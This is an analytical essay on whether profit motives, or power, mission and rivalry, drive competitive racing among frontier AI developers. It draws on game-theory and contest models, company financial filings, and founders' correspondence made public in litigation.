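# Whether profit incentives drive competitive racing in AI development

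## What racing means and how profit could cause it

People often describe the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models as racing. The usual explanation is that the first to build much more powerful systems might make larger profits than any firm has before, so none of them wants to come second. If profit drives the race, governments could slow it by taxing those profits, an approach proposed in 2023 as a way to take most of the money out of AI. But developers may also want to gain power, fulfill a mission, give their country an advantage, or earn scientific credit. A profit tax would not remove those motives, so much of the race might continue.

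A frontier developer is an organisation that builds the most capable general AI models of its time. It is racing when it moves faster, or spends less on safety, than it would if its rivals were not doing the same. Nobody can observe what it would have done in that case, so racing is easy to confuse with speed. A company with no rivals would still have reasons to hurry, because an earlier product brings in revenue sooner and some of the people it could help are ill now. Conversely, a developer that drops two weeks of safety tests because a competitor is about to launch is racing, even if it releases only one model a year.

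An experiment with pairs of players shows, on a small scale, the difference between racing a rival and hurrying for one's own reasons. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), each player chose in every round between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Whoever had gone further at the end won 100 units of experimental currency, though the winner risked a setback that would wipe out their whole payoff. Unsafe development also paid more in every round, so some of the haste can be explained without a rival. But the players' unsafe choices followed the state of the race rather than the level of risk, and someone hurrying purely for their own reasons would have had no reason to consider the other player's position.

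Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use a stricter meaning. They count an actor as racing only if its main motive is to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) before others, where AGI means AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work. On that test they concluded that no AGI race was under way, citing modest government investment, staff who still moved between leading laboratories, and the many frontier models that anyone could download. Those facts are weaker evidence against a race if racing comes in degrees, since a firm can be going just 10 percent faster than it would like.

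### Why both developers hurry

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a table to set out the standard explanation of why anyone would go faster than they would like, then argue against it. The table was meant for nations, but it works as well for two companies. Higher numbers mean better outcomes, and only their order matters.

| | B goes slowly | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes slowly** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
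| **A hurries** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B goes slowly, A gets 3 by going slowly and 4 by hurrying. If B hurries, A gets 0 by going slowly and 2 by hurrying. So A hurries whatever it expects B to do, and B reasons the same way. Both get 2, though each would have got 3 if both had gone slowly. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes an industry version in which every company invests less in safety than it would prefer and all keep roughly the same relative positions.

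Both temptation and fear push A to hurry. It gets 4 instead of 3 if it hurries while B goes slowly, and 0 if B hurries alone. A smaller prize can remove the temptation but not the fear. In a later version of the table, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff for hurrying alone from 4 to 3, because they doubt that arriving first would bring complete dominance. They put the payoff when both hurry at only 1, in line with their argument that racing is more dangerous than its advocates admit. A developer that trusts its rival to go slowly then gains nothing by hurrying, but one that expects its rival to hurry still does better to hurry, by 1 to 0. Shrinking the prize may therefore only make a truce possible, and somebody would still have to arrange it. The arithmetic is the same whether the prize is money or world domination, which is what Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum were discussing.

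Firms can also keep racing when they no longer expect an overall gain. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. It uses a contest model, in which rivals spend effort to raise their chance of winning a prize and the losers don't recover what they spent. In the model, once the number of firms passes a critical point, they all keep racing even though reaching AGI now brings a loss on average. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. A chief executive could therefore be sincere in warning that AI could end in disaster and asking for regulation, while still building it.

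### What the winner gets, and what money has to do with it

The prize is everything a developer gains by finishing ahead of its rivals, in money or otherwise. The commercial prize is the monetary part, meaning the extra profit or company value that goes to the leader. Only the extra counts, because income a developer would have anyway gives it no reason to race. A developer in third place, for example, may still sell a decent model at a profit. Non-monetary rewards, such as power, mission, prestige and scientific credit, are the parts of the prize that a profit tax does not reduce. The boundary is not always clear. A fortune buys political influence, for instance, so a tax that shrinks the fortune also reduces some of that influence.

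Money plays three roles in AI development, which arguments about profit tend to conflate. It can be a goal, because owners and investors want to be richer. It is also a condition of taking part, because even people who are indifferent to wealth need to raise or earn enough to pay for computing power and staff. This funding constraint alone can make a developer race if investors will back only the leaders. Money is also a sign of success, because staff, journalists and competitors can see from revenue and share prices who is ahead.

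A tax affects these roles unequally. It makes profit less attractive as a goal. It probably also makes funding harder to raise, because investors put in less when they expect less back, and this might slow even a developer whose founders never cared about profit. It would hardly change how developers rank against each other by revenue, since anyone can compare revenues before tax.

The roles profit plays are hard to tell apart from outside. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the founders of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, have committed to donate 80 percent of their wealth. Their company still sells products and raises capital. Someone watching them pursue revenue could attribute it to greed, to the need to pay for the next model, or to treating revenue as a measure of success.

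Profit can also drive a developer that isn't profitable today. Suppose, with invented figures, that the leader will end up with a prize worth $1 trillion and that a firm has a 10 percent chance of being the leader. That chance is worth $100 billion, so the firm can lose $10 billion a year for five years and still have made a reasonable bet. Now suppose that hurrying would raise its chance to 13 percent. The extra three points are worth $30 billion, so it makes sense to spend up to that much on going faster. The firms are racing once its rivals make the same calculation and match its spending, which brings its chance back down to 10 percent after the money has been spent.

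Investors valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion when its shares began trading in November 2026, according to AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026), although The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expected it to burn billions of dollars in its first years as a public company. Current losses are therefore no evidence against the profit explanation, but they are only weak evidence for it, since a wealthy backer with a mission would also accept such losses.

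### How much slower?

More exactly, the question is how much developers would slow down if the potential profits shrank and everything else stayed the same.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, works out an answer inside a contest model. Three laboratories each decide what share of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. The period in question begins with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Going slowly leaves more time for safety research, which lowers the chance of a catastrophe that would destroy the stakes of all three. Going fast improves a laboratory's odds of winning the commercial prize. The laboratories settle at the speed where

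V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here V is how much one more month of delay would reduce the accumulated danger. N is the number of laboratories, and r is the monthly discount rate, or how much value a reward loses by coming a month later. κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the laboratories stand to gain. With Gan's figures, the right-hand side is about 8.3 percent a month, 7.5 of which comes from the prize. A rule that bound all three laboratories would keep slowing them until V fell to r alone, 0.25 percent, because no laboratory loses the lead when all of them are delayed equally.

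| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period |
|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months |
| They race for a prize one third the size | 8.4% | about 29 months |
| The prize no longer depends on speed | 0.33% | 55 months |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 months |

These effects are very large and deserve some suspicion. Gan assumed the main inputs instead of estimating them, and chose κ so that the racing laboratories would spend exactly 50 percent. The laboratories also face no funding constraint, because their computing power doubles every six months whatever they do. Most important for the question about profit, the model contains a single prize, which Gan labels commercial, and every number would be the same if the label were "glory". The calculation is a good reason to think that speed could respond strongly to the size of the prize,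 but it doesn't show what the prize consists of, or therefore how much of it could be taxed.

Profit matters to racing if developers would slow down noticeably without the commercial prize, and hardly anyone would deny that they would. Profit is the main driver only if most of the racing would stop without that prize, which is a much stronger claim. Anyone who proposes to slow AI with a profit tax alone needs something close to the stronger claim to be true.

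Even the stronger claim is hard to pin down, because one cause can multiply the effect of another. In Gan's model, laboratories race partly for the prize and partly because each counts only its own share of the danger that its speed adds. Removing the prize first closes 91 percent of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. If each laboratory is first made to count all the danger it adds, the prize accounts for 39 percent of the gap. When Gan assumes a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed instead of 75 percent, the two figures fall to 69 and 20. So there may be no single fraction of the race that is "due to profit". The useful figure for judging a tax is how much laboratories would slow down if the money were removed and every other motive stayed in place.

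### Who is racing, and four views of why

As of late 2026, the main developers are all companies or parts of companies. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, which pledge to balance shareholders' interests with the public good. OpenAI is controlled by a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation. It filed confidentially in June for a possible share listing, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has ruled out a listing this year (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). Anthropic's shares trade on the Nasdaq exchange. Shortly before trading began, the separate Long Term Benefit Trust had the right to elect four of the company's seven directors (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). Meta and Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, are also listed companies. Elon Musk's xAI merged with the rocket company SpaceX early in the year and is now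 called SpaceXAI (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*). SpaceX went public in June (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). Among the leading Chinese laboratories, Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, is a listed company, and DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer. Comparing today's developers therefore cannot show how a frontier developer without shareholders would behave.

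People who think profit is the main driver expect most of the racing to stop if the commercial prize disappears. Others believe that founders and governments want power, a mission achieved or a lead over rival nations, and would race for those even without profit. Some point to researchers, who want to be first to a discovery and whose careers depend on publishing, and expect them to keep up the pace whoever pays their salaries. Still others think profit can restrain developers, because a company with customers and a valuable business has a lot to lose from a disaster.

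## The case that profit is the main driver

The 2023 proposal to take most of the money out of AI was based on the claim that profit is at the core of the race. Programmers had just begun wrapping language models in extra software and found that this alone made the models much more useful. The proposal predicted that investors would notice, and warned that trillions of dollars could pour into profitable uses of AI with little regard for the danger. Once the money had arrived, it argued, it would be hard to steer the technology or stop companies from racing.

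The proposed remedy was to make AI a worse investment. Governments would tax the profits from AI, either at the companies that build and sell models or at every business that uses certain kinds of model. The author asked readers how feasible they found a limited tax of 20 percent and an ambitious one of 80 percent or more. Regulators could also limit commercial use by making companies prove that a model met strict safety standards before they sold products built on it. Non-profit research would be exempt. Some of the tax revenue would pay for non-profit safety research, because safety jobs inside companies might disappear along with the investment. The author estimated that this would cost $160 million a year, based on a count of about 400 safety researchers in 2022 and an assumed $400,000 a year for each. That is about 0.04 percent of what the United States collects in corporate tax.

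The author conceded that researchers would still want high-profile publications and might still push for risky breakthroughs to get them, but suspected that this pressure would be considerably weaker. The plan depends heavily on that guess, for which the author gave no evidence. The claim about profit was also a judgment, which the author said seemed clear. That claim is easier to check now because two frontier developers, SpaceX and Anthropic, sold shares to the public in 2026 and had to disclose their finances first.

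### From an expected market to the next model

If profit drives the race, it should speed up AI development in roughly this way. Investors expect an enormous market and put a high value on any company that might lead it. That valuation helps the company raise money for computing power, which brings large bills that the company can pay only by winning and keeping customers. Customers switch to better models, so the company has to release its next model before its rivals release theirs.

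SpaceX has published the boldest figure for the market. Its filing put the company's total addressable market at $28.5 trillion, a measure that Reuters' *SpaceX conquered the stars, now eyes bigger opportunity in AI* (2026) defines as the maximum revenue a company could earn. AI accounted for 93 percent of it, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026), and rockets and satellite internet for most of the rest. The AI portion included $22.7 trillion for business applications but only $760 billion for consumer subscriptions, according to Fortune (2026). All these figures exclude China and Russia.

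*The AGI Windfall Mirage* (Graylin, 2026) estimates that the world spends only $5 trillion to $6 trillion on software and information technology. Graylin, a technology executive who now studies the economics of AI, infers that the rest of SpaceX's $22.7 trillion figure must be wages. On this reading, SpaceX expects businesses to pay for AI instead of office workers, whose labour is worth about $30 trillion a year worldwide. SpaceX's figure is a ceiling in a document meant to attract investors, so it is not a reliable forecast. But even 1 percent of it would be $227 billion, about seven times what Anthropic would earn in a year at its early 2026 rate.

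Share prices reflect hopes of this kind. Anthropic was worth $183 billion in December 2025, according to Fortune (2026), and $965 billion at a later private funding round, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. It began trading in November at a value of $1.5 trillion, about 32 times the annual revenue rate of $47 billion it had reported in May. Revenue had probably grown by November, making the true multiple lower, but that price still makes sense only to investors who expect far larger profits later. SpaceX was worth $1.77 trillion when it listed in June.

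AI developers also compete to raise money. Anthropic filed its first confidential papers to go public in June, ahead of OpenAI. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* reported analysts' argument that going first could be decisive, because investors might not have the appetite for two giant AI listings at once. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic in the lead at that point but warned that Google, which was planning to raise $80 billion for its own AI expansion, could soon end that lead. OpenAI has since put off its listing. If the analysts were right, a developer can fall behind by reaching investors second, even if its models are just as good.

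Most of the money goes on computing power. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of the year show how quickly the scale has changed:

| January to June | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.3 billion |
| Computing and infrastructure costs | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Operating loss | $2.14 billion | $0.69 billion |
| Cash from operations | −$1.5 billion | +$3.9 billion |

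Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year, but this is a poor measure of how its business performed. Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that $72.4 billion of the loss is an accounting charge. The charge arose because investors valued the company more highly, which raised the value of notes they can convert into shares.

More importantly, the table shows that Anthropic's computing costs were twice its revenue in early 2025, so investors had to pay for them. A year later they were 55 percent of its revenue, and customers could cover them. The company's ability to stay at the frontier now depends much more on its sales.

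Anthropic has also promised to spend far more. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) describes one equipment lease with rent of about $125.2 billion over five years. That is about $25 billion a year, or about three quarters of Anthropic's annual revenue at its first-half rate. Some of Anthropic's contracts require payment even for computing power it doesn't use, and missing certain payments could put it in default on other agreements. Its customers have committed to much less. Usage-based sales brought in 80 percent of revenue, and many customers have made no long-term commitment, so they could cut their spending next month while Anthropic's rent stayed the same.

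This mismatch is the best evidence in the filing for the profit explanation. It gives Anthropic a pressing reason to stay ahead of its rivals, even if nobody is greedy. The bills require speed only because a rival may release a better model first. If every developer slowed down equally, Anthropic's customers would have nowhere better to go, and it could pay its rent while releasing new models more slowly.

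Goldman Sachs expects more than $7 trillion of spending on AI over five years. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, Mills (2026) argues that frontier developers will have to make a profit on that investment, which means outpacing competitors, and that companies preparing to go public face pressure to keep improving their models to justify their valuations.

The last step, from keeping customers to building a more capable model, is weaker than it looks. Graylin agrees that AI customers have no loyalty, but they leave for several reasons. Mills notes that some may switch to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because these can be cheaper. A company that fears losing those customers might do better to cut prices than to train a more powerful model. According to Graylin, Anthropic gained paying subscribers who left OpenAI in protest at its contract with the Pentagon.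 Companies therefore put some of their effort to keep customers into price and reputation rather than speed.

### Whose profit?

Over time, the need for funding could also leave only profit-seeking companies at the frontier, whatever their founders wanted. Investors and suppliers of computing power have to justify enormous spending, so they favour companies that promise a return. A developer that passed up revenue for the sake of caution would struggle to pay for its next generation of chips and would fall behind.

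Anthropic is a partial test of this argument, because its investors cannot outvote its founders. The seven founders keep 50.1 percent of the votes, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*. But shareholders can still sell, or decline to buy the next issue of shares. The founders could choose to go slowly and accept a lower share price, but they could not then be sure of paying for the computing power they have already ordered.

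Employees also have a financial stake. Anthropic reports an adjusted operating profit of $1.62 billion for the half-year, compared with an operating loss of $693 million under standard accounting rules. The difference, about $2.3 billion, consists of stock-based pay and non-cash charitable donations. Even if only half of that were stock pay, it would come to more than $200,000 for each of the 5,300 people the company employed at the end of September. Employees paid in stock lose money when their company loses its lead, which may make them less willing to support a slowdown. But Anthropic warned investors that many employees had joined for its safety mission and might leave if they thought the company was failing it. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI over safety concerns in 2024.

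The finances fit the profit explanation well, but a founder driven by a mission would also need chips, sign leases and pursue customers. Distinguishing the two motives requires evidence from cases where making money and finishing first call for different decisions.

*Anthropic's S-1*, a review of the public record by the investment platform Augment, describes a reported contract from SpaceX's filing under which Anthropic pays xAI, SpaceX's AI division, $1.25 billion a month for computing power. The two companies compete to build frontier AI. A developer that put winning first would presumably keep its computing power, or at least not rent it to a rival that was ahead, but SpaceX accepted $15 billion a year for it. This is only weak evidence that SpaceX values money more than winning, because the company may have had capacity it couldn't yet use, and it can spend the rent on its own models.

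### A prize that may not exist

Graylin accepts that AI developers and investors are pursuing enormous profits. In Graylin's view, many laboratory heads and their backers believe that whoever reaches AGI first will capture close to the value of all white-collar work. But Graylin argues that competition will prevent this. As AI becomes cheaper, most of the benefit will go first to the businesses that use it and then, through lower prices, to their customers. Cheap models good enough for ordinary work will also take much of the market that frontier developers expected to dominate.

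Graylin cites Cisco as a precedent. The company sold the equipment that carried internet traffic, and in March 2000 it became the world's most valuable company. Its investors were right that the internet would bring enormous change, but the shares fell by more than 85 percent over the next two years and did not regain their peak until December 2025.

Even if Graylin is right, profit could still be the main driver, because companies act on the profits they expect. A false belief in a $20 trillion market leads to the same spending as a true one. If expected profits drive the race and those expectations collapse, the race should slow sharply even without a tax. A crash in AI shares would therefore test how much the race depends on the profit motive, but only roughly, because it would also leave developers short of funds to race for other reasons.

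### Gan's model, term by term

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), which Gan cites as a forerunner, presents a simple model of how the value of coming first can weaken safety. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has some level of ability and decides how much of it to give up for precautions. The team with the most ability left wins, and the fewer precautions the winner took, the more likely a disaster is. Teams take bigger risks the more they dislike a rival winning. The model doesn't specify why they dislike it, so it can describe a company that cares only about its own profits and gets nothing from a rival's victory, but also a government that expects to be conquered if a rival wins.

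Gan's own model gives the prize an explicit value. Each laboratory fixes its research spending for the whole period, at the share of its computing power that makes this quantity as large as possible:

payoff = e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (Πp + B)

The first factor is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe, where H is the total danger accumulated by all three laboratories. The second discounts later rewards, where T is the number of months the laboratory takes to finish and r is the monthly discount rate, which Gan sets at 0.25 percent. The bracket is the laboratory's payoff if nothing goes wrong. B is the value of its business whether or not it wins, Π is the commercial prize, and p is its chance of winning it. Going faster benefits the laboratory by lowering T and raising p, but it also raises H.

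A head start improves a laboratory's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it. Each month ahead multiplies its odds against a rival by e^κ. Gan's value for κ is 0.075, so a month multiplies the odds by about 1.08 and a year by about 2.5. A laboratory that finished a year before two equal rivals would have a 55 percent chance of the prize instead of 33 percent.

Gan also assumes that the prize, Π, is three times as large as B, the value of each laboratory's own business. When the three laboratories are level, each can expect a third of the prize, which is worth B, plus its own business. The prize then makes up half of the total at stake. This fraction, π, equals Π/(Π + NB), where N is the number of laboratories.

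Now suppose that only one laboratory finishes a month sooner. Its rewards are worth 0.25 percent more because they arrive earlier. Its chance of winning also rises by about 1.7 percentage points. With a prize of 3B, that increase is worth 0.05B, or 2.5 percent of the 2B it could expect before. The total gain is 2.75 percent, or r + κ(N − 1)π/N in symbols.

Against this it sets the extra danger. V is the danger that everyone would avoid if all three laboratories took a month longer. When only one of them speeds up, it adds about a third of V. The laboratory goes on speeding up until that third outweighs its gain of 2.75 percent, which happens when V reaches 8.25 percent. Multiplying both sides by three gives the earlier formula, now with Gan's numbers underneath:

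V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

8.25% = 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5

Gan rounds the result to 8.3 percent a month and calls it a hurdle because a racing lab will delay another month only if doing so reduces the danger by at least that much.

A common rule leaves every laboratory's chance of winning unchanged, so each loses only the 0.25 percent from waiting and avoids all of V. The threshold for waiting to be worthwhile is therefore 33 times lower than when laboratories race.

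The contest for the prize accounts for 7.5 of the 8 percentage points between the two hurdles. The other 0.5 arises because a laboratory that hurries puts its rivals' businesses at risk as well as its own, but considers only the risk to its own. Gan calls this disregarded risk to rivals the hazard externality.

Competition intensifies as more laboratories enter, because each has more rivals to take the prize from. In Gan's model, each laboratory devotes 11 percent of its computing power to capability research when there are two laboratories. The share rises to 50 percent with three and 95 percent with four, the most the model allows. This result assumes that the industry's danger at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of laboratories. If each new laboratory adds its own danger, the others may slow down when it enters, but the total risk still rises in Gan's calculations.

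The strength of the contest matters just as much. If a head start counted for half as much, three laboratories would spend only 8 percent on research. Gan mentions customers who can switch to a later model as one reason finishing first might not settle who leads. This can be consistent with the evidence from Anthropic's filing that customers who can leave keep the company hurrying. Easy switching makes today's lead worth less in the long run, but it also means a company has to win customers again whenever a better model appears. Gan's model has one contest for one final prize, so it includes only the first effect. It also leaves out the money that laboratories earn from customers along the way, so rent and monthly sales don't affect speed in it.

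### What the model attributes to the contest

Gan measures the effect of the contest by removing it, so that each laboratory still has a one-in-three chance of the prize, whatever its speed. Gan separately removes the hazard externality by making each laboratory count all the danger that its research adds. When both are removed, the laboratories work at the same speed as under the common rule. The table gives the results for two assumptions about how likely a catastrophe is if the laboratories race at full speed.

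| | 75% chance of catastrophe when racing | 25% chance of catastrophe when racing |
|---|---|---|
| **Computing power spent on capability research** | | |
| Racing | 50% | 50% |
| Contest removed | 0.33% | 5.2% |
| Hazard externality removed | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Both removed | 0.06% | 0.72% |
| **Share of the extra risk due to the contest** | | |
| If removed first | 91% | 69% |
| If removed second | 39% | 20% |
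| Average | 65% | 44% |

In the more dangerous case, the risk of catastrophe is 75 percent under racing and about 6 percent under the common rule, a gap of 69 percentage points. If Gan removes the contest first, the risk falls to 12 percent, which closes 63 of those points. If Gan removes the hazard externality first, the risk falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest then closes only the remaining 27 points.

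The order matters because a laboratory that counts only a third of the danger behaves as though every gain from speed were three times as large, and the prize is the largest of those gains. Someone arguing that profit dominates could quote the 91 percent, and a sceptic could quote the 39 percent from the same calculation. Averaging the two figures gives both orders equal weight, but the result is a compromise and not a better measurement.

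The contest matters less in the less dangerous case. The gap between racing and the common rule shrinks to 21 points, of which the contest explains about 15 if Gan removes it first and about 4 if Gan removes it second. Averaged over the two orders, the hazard externality accounts for more of the extra risk than the contest does. How much profit is to blame therefore depends partly on how dangerous AI is.

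Removing one company's interest in the prize would reduce the risk much less than removing everyone's. If one company slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two still spend 35 percent of their computing power on research, and the risk falls only from 75 to 57 percent. A company that didn't care about money could still be in an industry that was racing.

Gan chose κ to reproduce an assumed racing speed, so none of these percentages is a measurement of the AI industry. At that speed, V is 8.25 percent. Impatience and the hazard externality together explain only 0.75 percentage points of it. The contest looks powerful because κ was set to make up the other 7.5.

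The result is stable within the model when Gan assumes a different speed. If racing laboratories spend 25 percent on research instead of 50, κ falls from 0.075 to 0.061, and removing the contest first still closes 90 percent of the gap. But testing the claim about profit would require evidence from outside the model. Since κ roughly represents how many customers a developer gains for each month it is ahead, data on those gains would be a start.

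The fitting procedure also fails if AI is safer than Gan's two cases assume. Below a full-speed risk of about 11.8 percent, no value of κ makes laboratories spend half their computing power on research. At a risk of 10 percent, for example, V at that speed is only 0.63 percent a month. That is less than the 0.75 percent from impatience and the hazard externality, so even without a contest, the laboratories would go faster than Gan assumes.

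Gan cites surveys of AI researchers that give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent for the chance of a catastrophe. Gan argues, reasonably, that the risk during a period of very rapid progress should be higher than these general estimates. But anyone who thinks the survey estimates are about right even for that period could not use this model to blame the race on profit. At that level of risk, the laboratories in the model would hurry because waiting added too little safety to justify the delay.

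## The case that power, mission and national rivalry drive the race

A developer can race without wanting a prize if it fears what a rival would do after winning. A profit tax would not reduce that fear, because a developer that thinks a competitor would build AGI carelessly, or use it to seize power, has the same reason to finish first however much profit the winner keeps.

The economist Cowen (2026), in *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*, thinks the people who run the leading American AI companies want power, in the broad sense of being able to achieve things before anyone else can. He had been reading an advance copy of *The AGI Chronicles*, a history of the race by the journalist Kevin Roose, and took its main theme to be the rivalry between Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk. Each of them thinks it would be unsafe for the others to have very powerful AI,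 and sincerely believes that the world would be better off if his own company had that power. All three are already rich, so Cowen finds it too cynical to explain their manoeuvring by money alone. He concludes from their behaviour that “who gets it is the most important thing of all”.

This would explain why the same people warn about AI and hurry to build it. If the technology is dangerous, it matters more who controls it, so the danger is a reason to build it faster.

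Cowen also proposes a test: a good theory of these companies should explain why they keep buying more computing power, which is expensive, while their leaders talk about a pause. Fear of rivals explains that, but so does profit. The three men's wealth is also weaker evidence against a profit motive than it sounds. Another billion dollars may matter little to Musk, but it matters to the investors who supply the capital and to employees who hold shares.

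VandeHei (2026), in *How to think about the AI gods*, summarises Roose's portraits of three leaders, only one of whom closely fits Cowen's description. Amodei used to give every new employee a history of the atomic bomb. He has compared himself to Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction and later drafted the letter that persuaded the United States to build a bomb before Germany did. VandeHei concludes that Amodei feels he must develop AI before someone reckless does, but VandeHei can't tell whether that is China or Altman, or what Altman's own purpose is. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had expected scientists and world leaders to develop AI together and to show it to the public only once they had solved the big problems. He is now in a race he didn't want. Fear of the others could explain this, but he also works for a listed company whose main business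 AI threatens.

Other insiders say they would like to stop racing. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that “racing forward at all costs seems absurd” to anyone who understands what is at stake. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) found executives and researchers asking governments and rivals to impose restraint on the whole field, because they could not safely slow down alone. Their requests are consistent with either fear of rivals or worry about market share.

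### What OpenAI's founders wrote to each other

Private messages are better evidence of motive than public statements, and Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made years of such messages public. Musk helped found OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015 and gave it about $38 million. He left in 2018, started the rival xAI in 2023, and later accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of enriching themselves by straying from its mission (Legum, 2026, *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk*).

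The earliest messages are about rivals. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, so it would be good if someone other than Google built it first. OpenAI did not exist yet, so Altman had no AI business to protect. According to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, Musk wrote in 2016 that DeepMind was causing him extreme mental stress and that its victory would be very bad news, because he believed its philosophy was "one mind to rule the world".

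By 2017 OpenAI's founders also feared each other. In an email quoted in *OpenAI email archives*, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, reminded Musk that they all feared an "AGI dictatorship" under Hassabis. They argued that it would therefore be a bad idea to set up a company in which Musk could become the dictator instead. They told him that he claimed not to want control of the final AGI but had shown in negotiations that absolute control was extremely important to him. In the same email they asked Altman whether he wanted to be chief executive for political reasons, as ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* reports, and told him that they had been unable to trust his judgement fully.

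Some of this distrust continued after the negotiations. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in 2026 that Altman had once told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she said no. Such testimony would give a rival some reason not to want Altman to win.

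Money also appears in the record, mostly as something the founders needed. According to OpenAI, they calculated in early 2017 that AGI would cost billions of dollars a year, far more than they thought a non-profit could raise. Musk later said, “This needs billions per year immediately or forget it.” As a non-profit, OpenAI raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors, according to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024).

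Other passages in Brockman's private journal from 2017 look worse. He considered telling Musk that OpenAI was committed to staying a non-profit, but wrote that if it became a company three months later, “it was a lie”. He also wrote that making the change without Musk would be “pretty morally bankrupt”, according to TBPN Digest's *Elon vs. OpenAI* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* quotes Musk's lawyer as saying there was substantial evidence that OpenAI's leaders had made false promises to enrich themselves. OpenAI replied in *The truth Elon left out* (2026) that Musk had picked out snippets that read very differently in context.

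These entries are good evidence that Brockman worried about deceiving Musk. They are weaker evidence of greed, because OpenAI's need for computing power would also have pushed him towards a for-profit company. A jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but its verdict on OpenAI's liability does not settle why the founders acted as they did.

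OpenAI's founders broadly agreed on creating a for-profit company, but their partnership ended in a dispute over who would run it. Musk wanted "unequivocal" control, at least at the start. The others offered equal shares, with perhaps more for anyone who put in cash. An adviser who carried messages between them counted more than 20 versions of the plan, none of which worked, according to AIChief's *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman*. Musk also proposed a merger with his car company, Tesla, which would have given OpenAI a wealthy parent company.

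Musk could have taken a large stake without control, and the others could have accepted Tesla's backing. Both sides turned down a lucrative deal because of who would be in charge, which suggests that neither wanted only money. The episode isn't conclusive, because control of a company is itself worth money and much of this account comes from people defending themselves in court. But it is one of the few known cases in which people had to choose between money and control.

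### Wanting to win costs more than wanting profit

Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, show mathematically why someone with those priorities might push harder than someone who wants to be rich. Two teams invest in research, and the one that builds AGI gets a prize worth 1. If a team invests x and its rival invests y, the team's chance of winning is

p = ax / (b + x + y)

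Here a is the team's highest possible chance of success, given its talent and technology. The number b measures how hard the research is, so a team can fail even without competitors. Each unit of investment costs c, whether or not the team wins.

Suppose first that the rival stays out, so that y is zero. A team that cares only about winning keeps investing for as long as it can expect to break even. Its expected winnings, ax/(b + x), then equal its costs, cx, which gives

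x = a/c − b

A team that wants profit stops earlier, once another unit of investment would cost more than it adds to expected winnings. That happens at

x = √(ab/c) − b

With a = 1, c = 1 and b = 0.25, the two teams behave very differently:

| | Team that wants to win | Team that wants profit |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Chance of building AGI | 75% | 50% |
| Expected profit | 0 | 0.25 |

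The team that wants to win gives up all of its expected profit to improve its chances. It invests three times as much as a team that wants to maximize profit, which raises its chance of winning by 25 percentage points.

A team's goal also affects who else takes part. Imagine a weaker team that wants to win but could afford to invest only 0.5 even if it were alone. If the leader is mission-driven and invests 0.75, the weaker team stays out because it could not break even. If the leader wants profit, the weaker team enters and, according to the formulas, outspends the leader by 0.31 to 0.19. Replacing the mission-driven leader with a profit-seeker therefore lowers total investment from 0.75 to 0.5 in this example, but leaves two teams competing instead of one.

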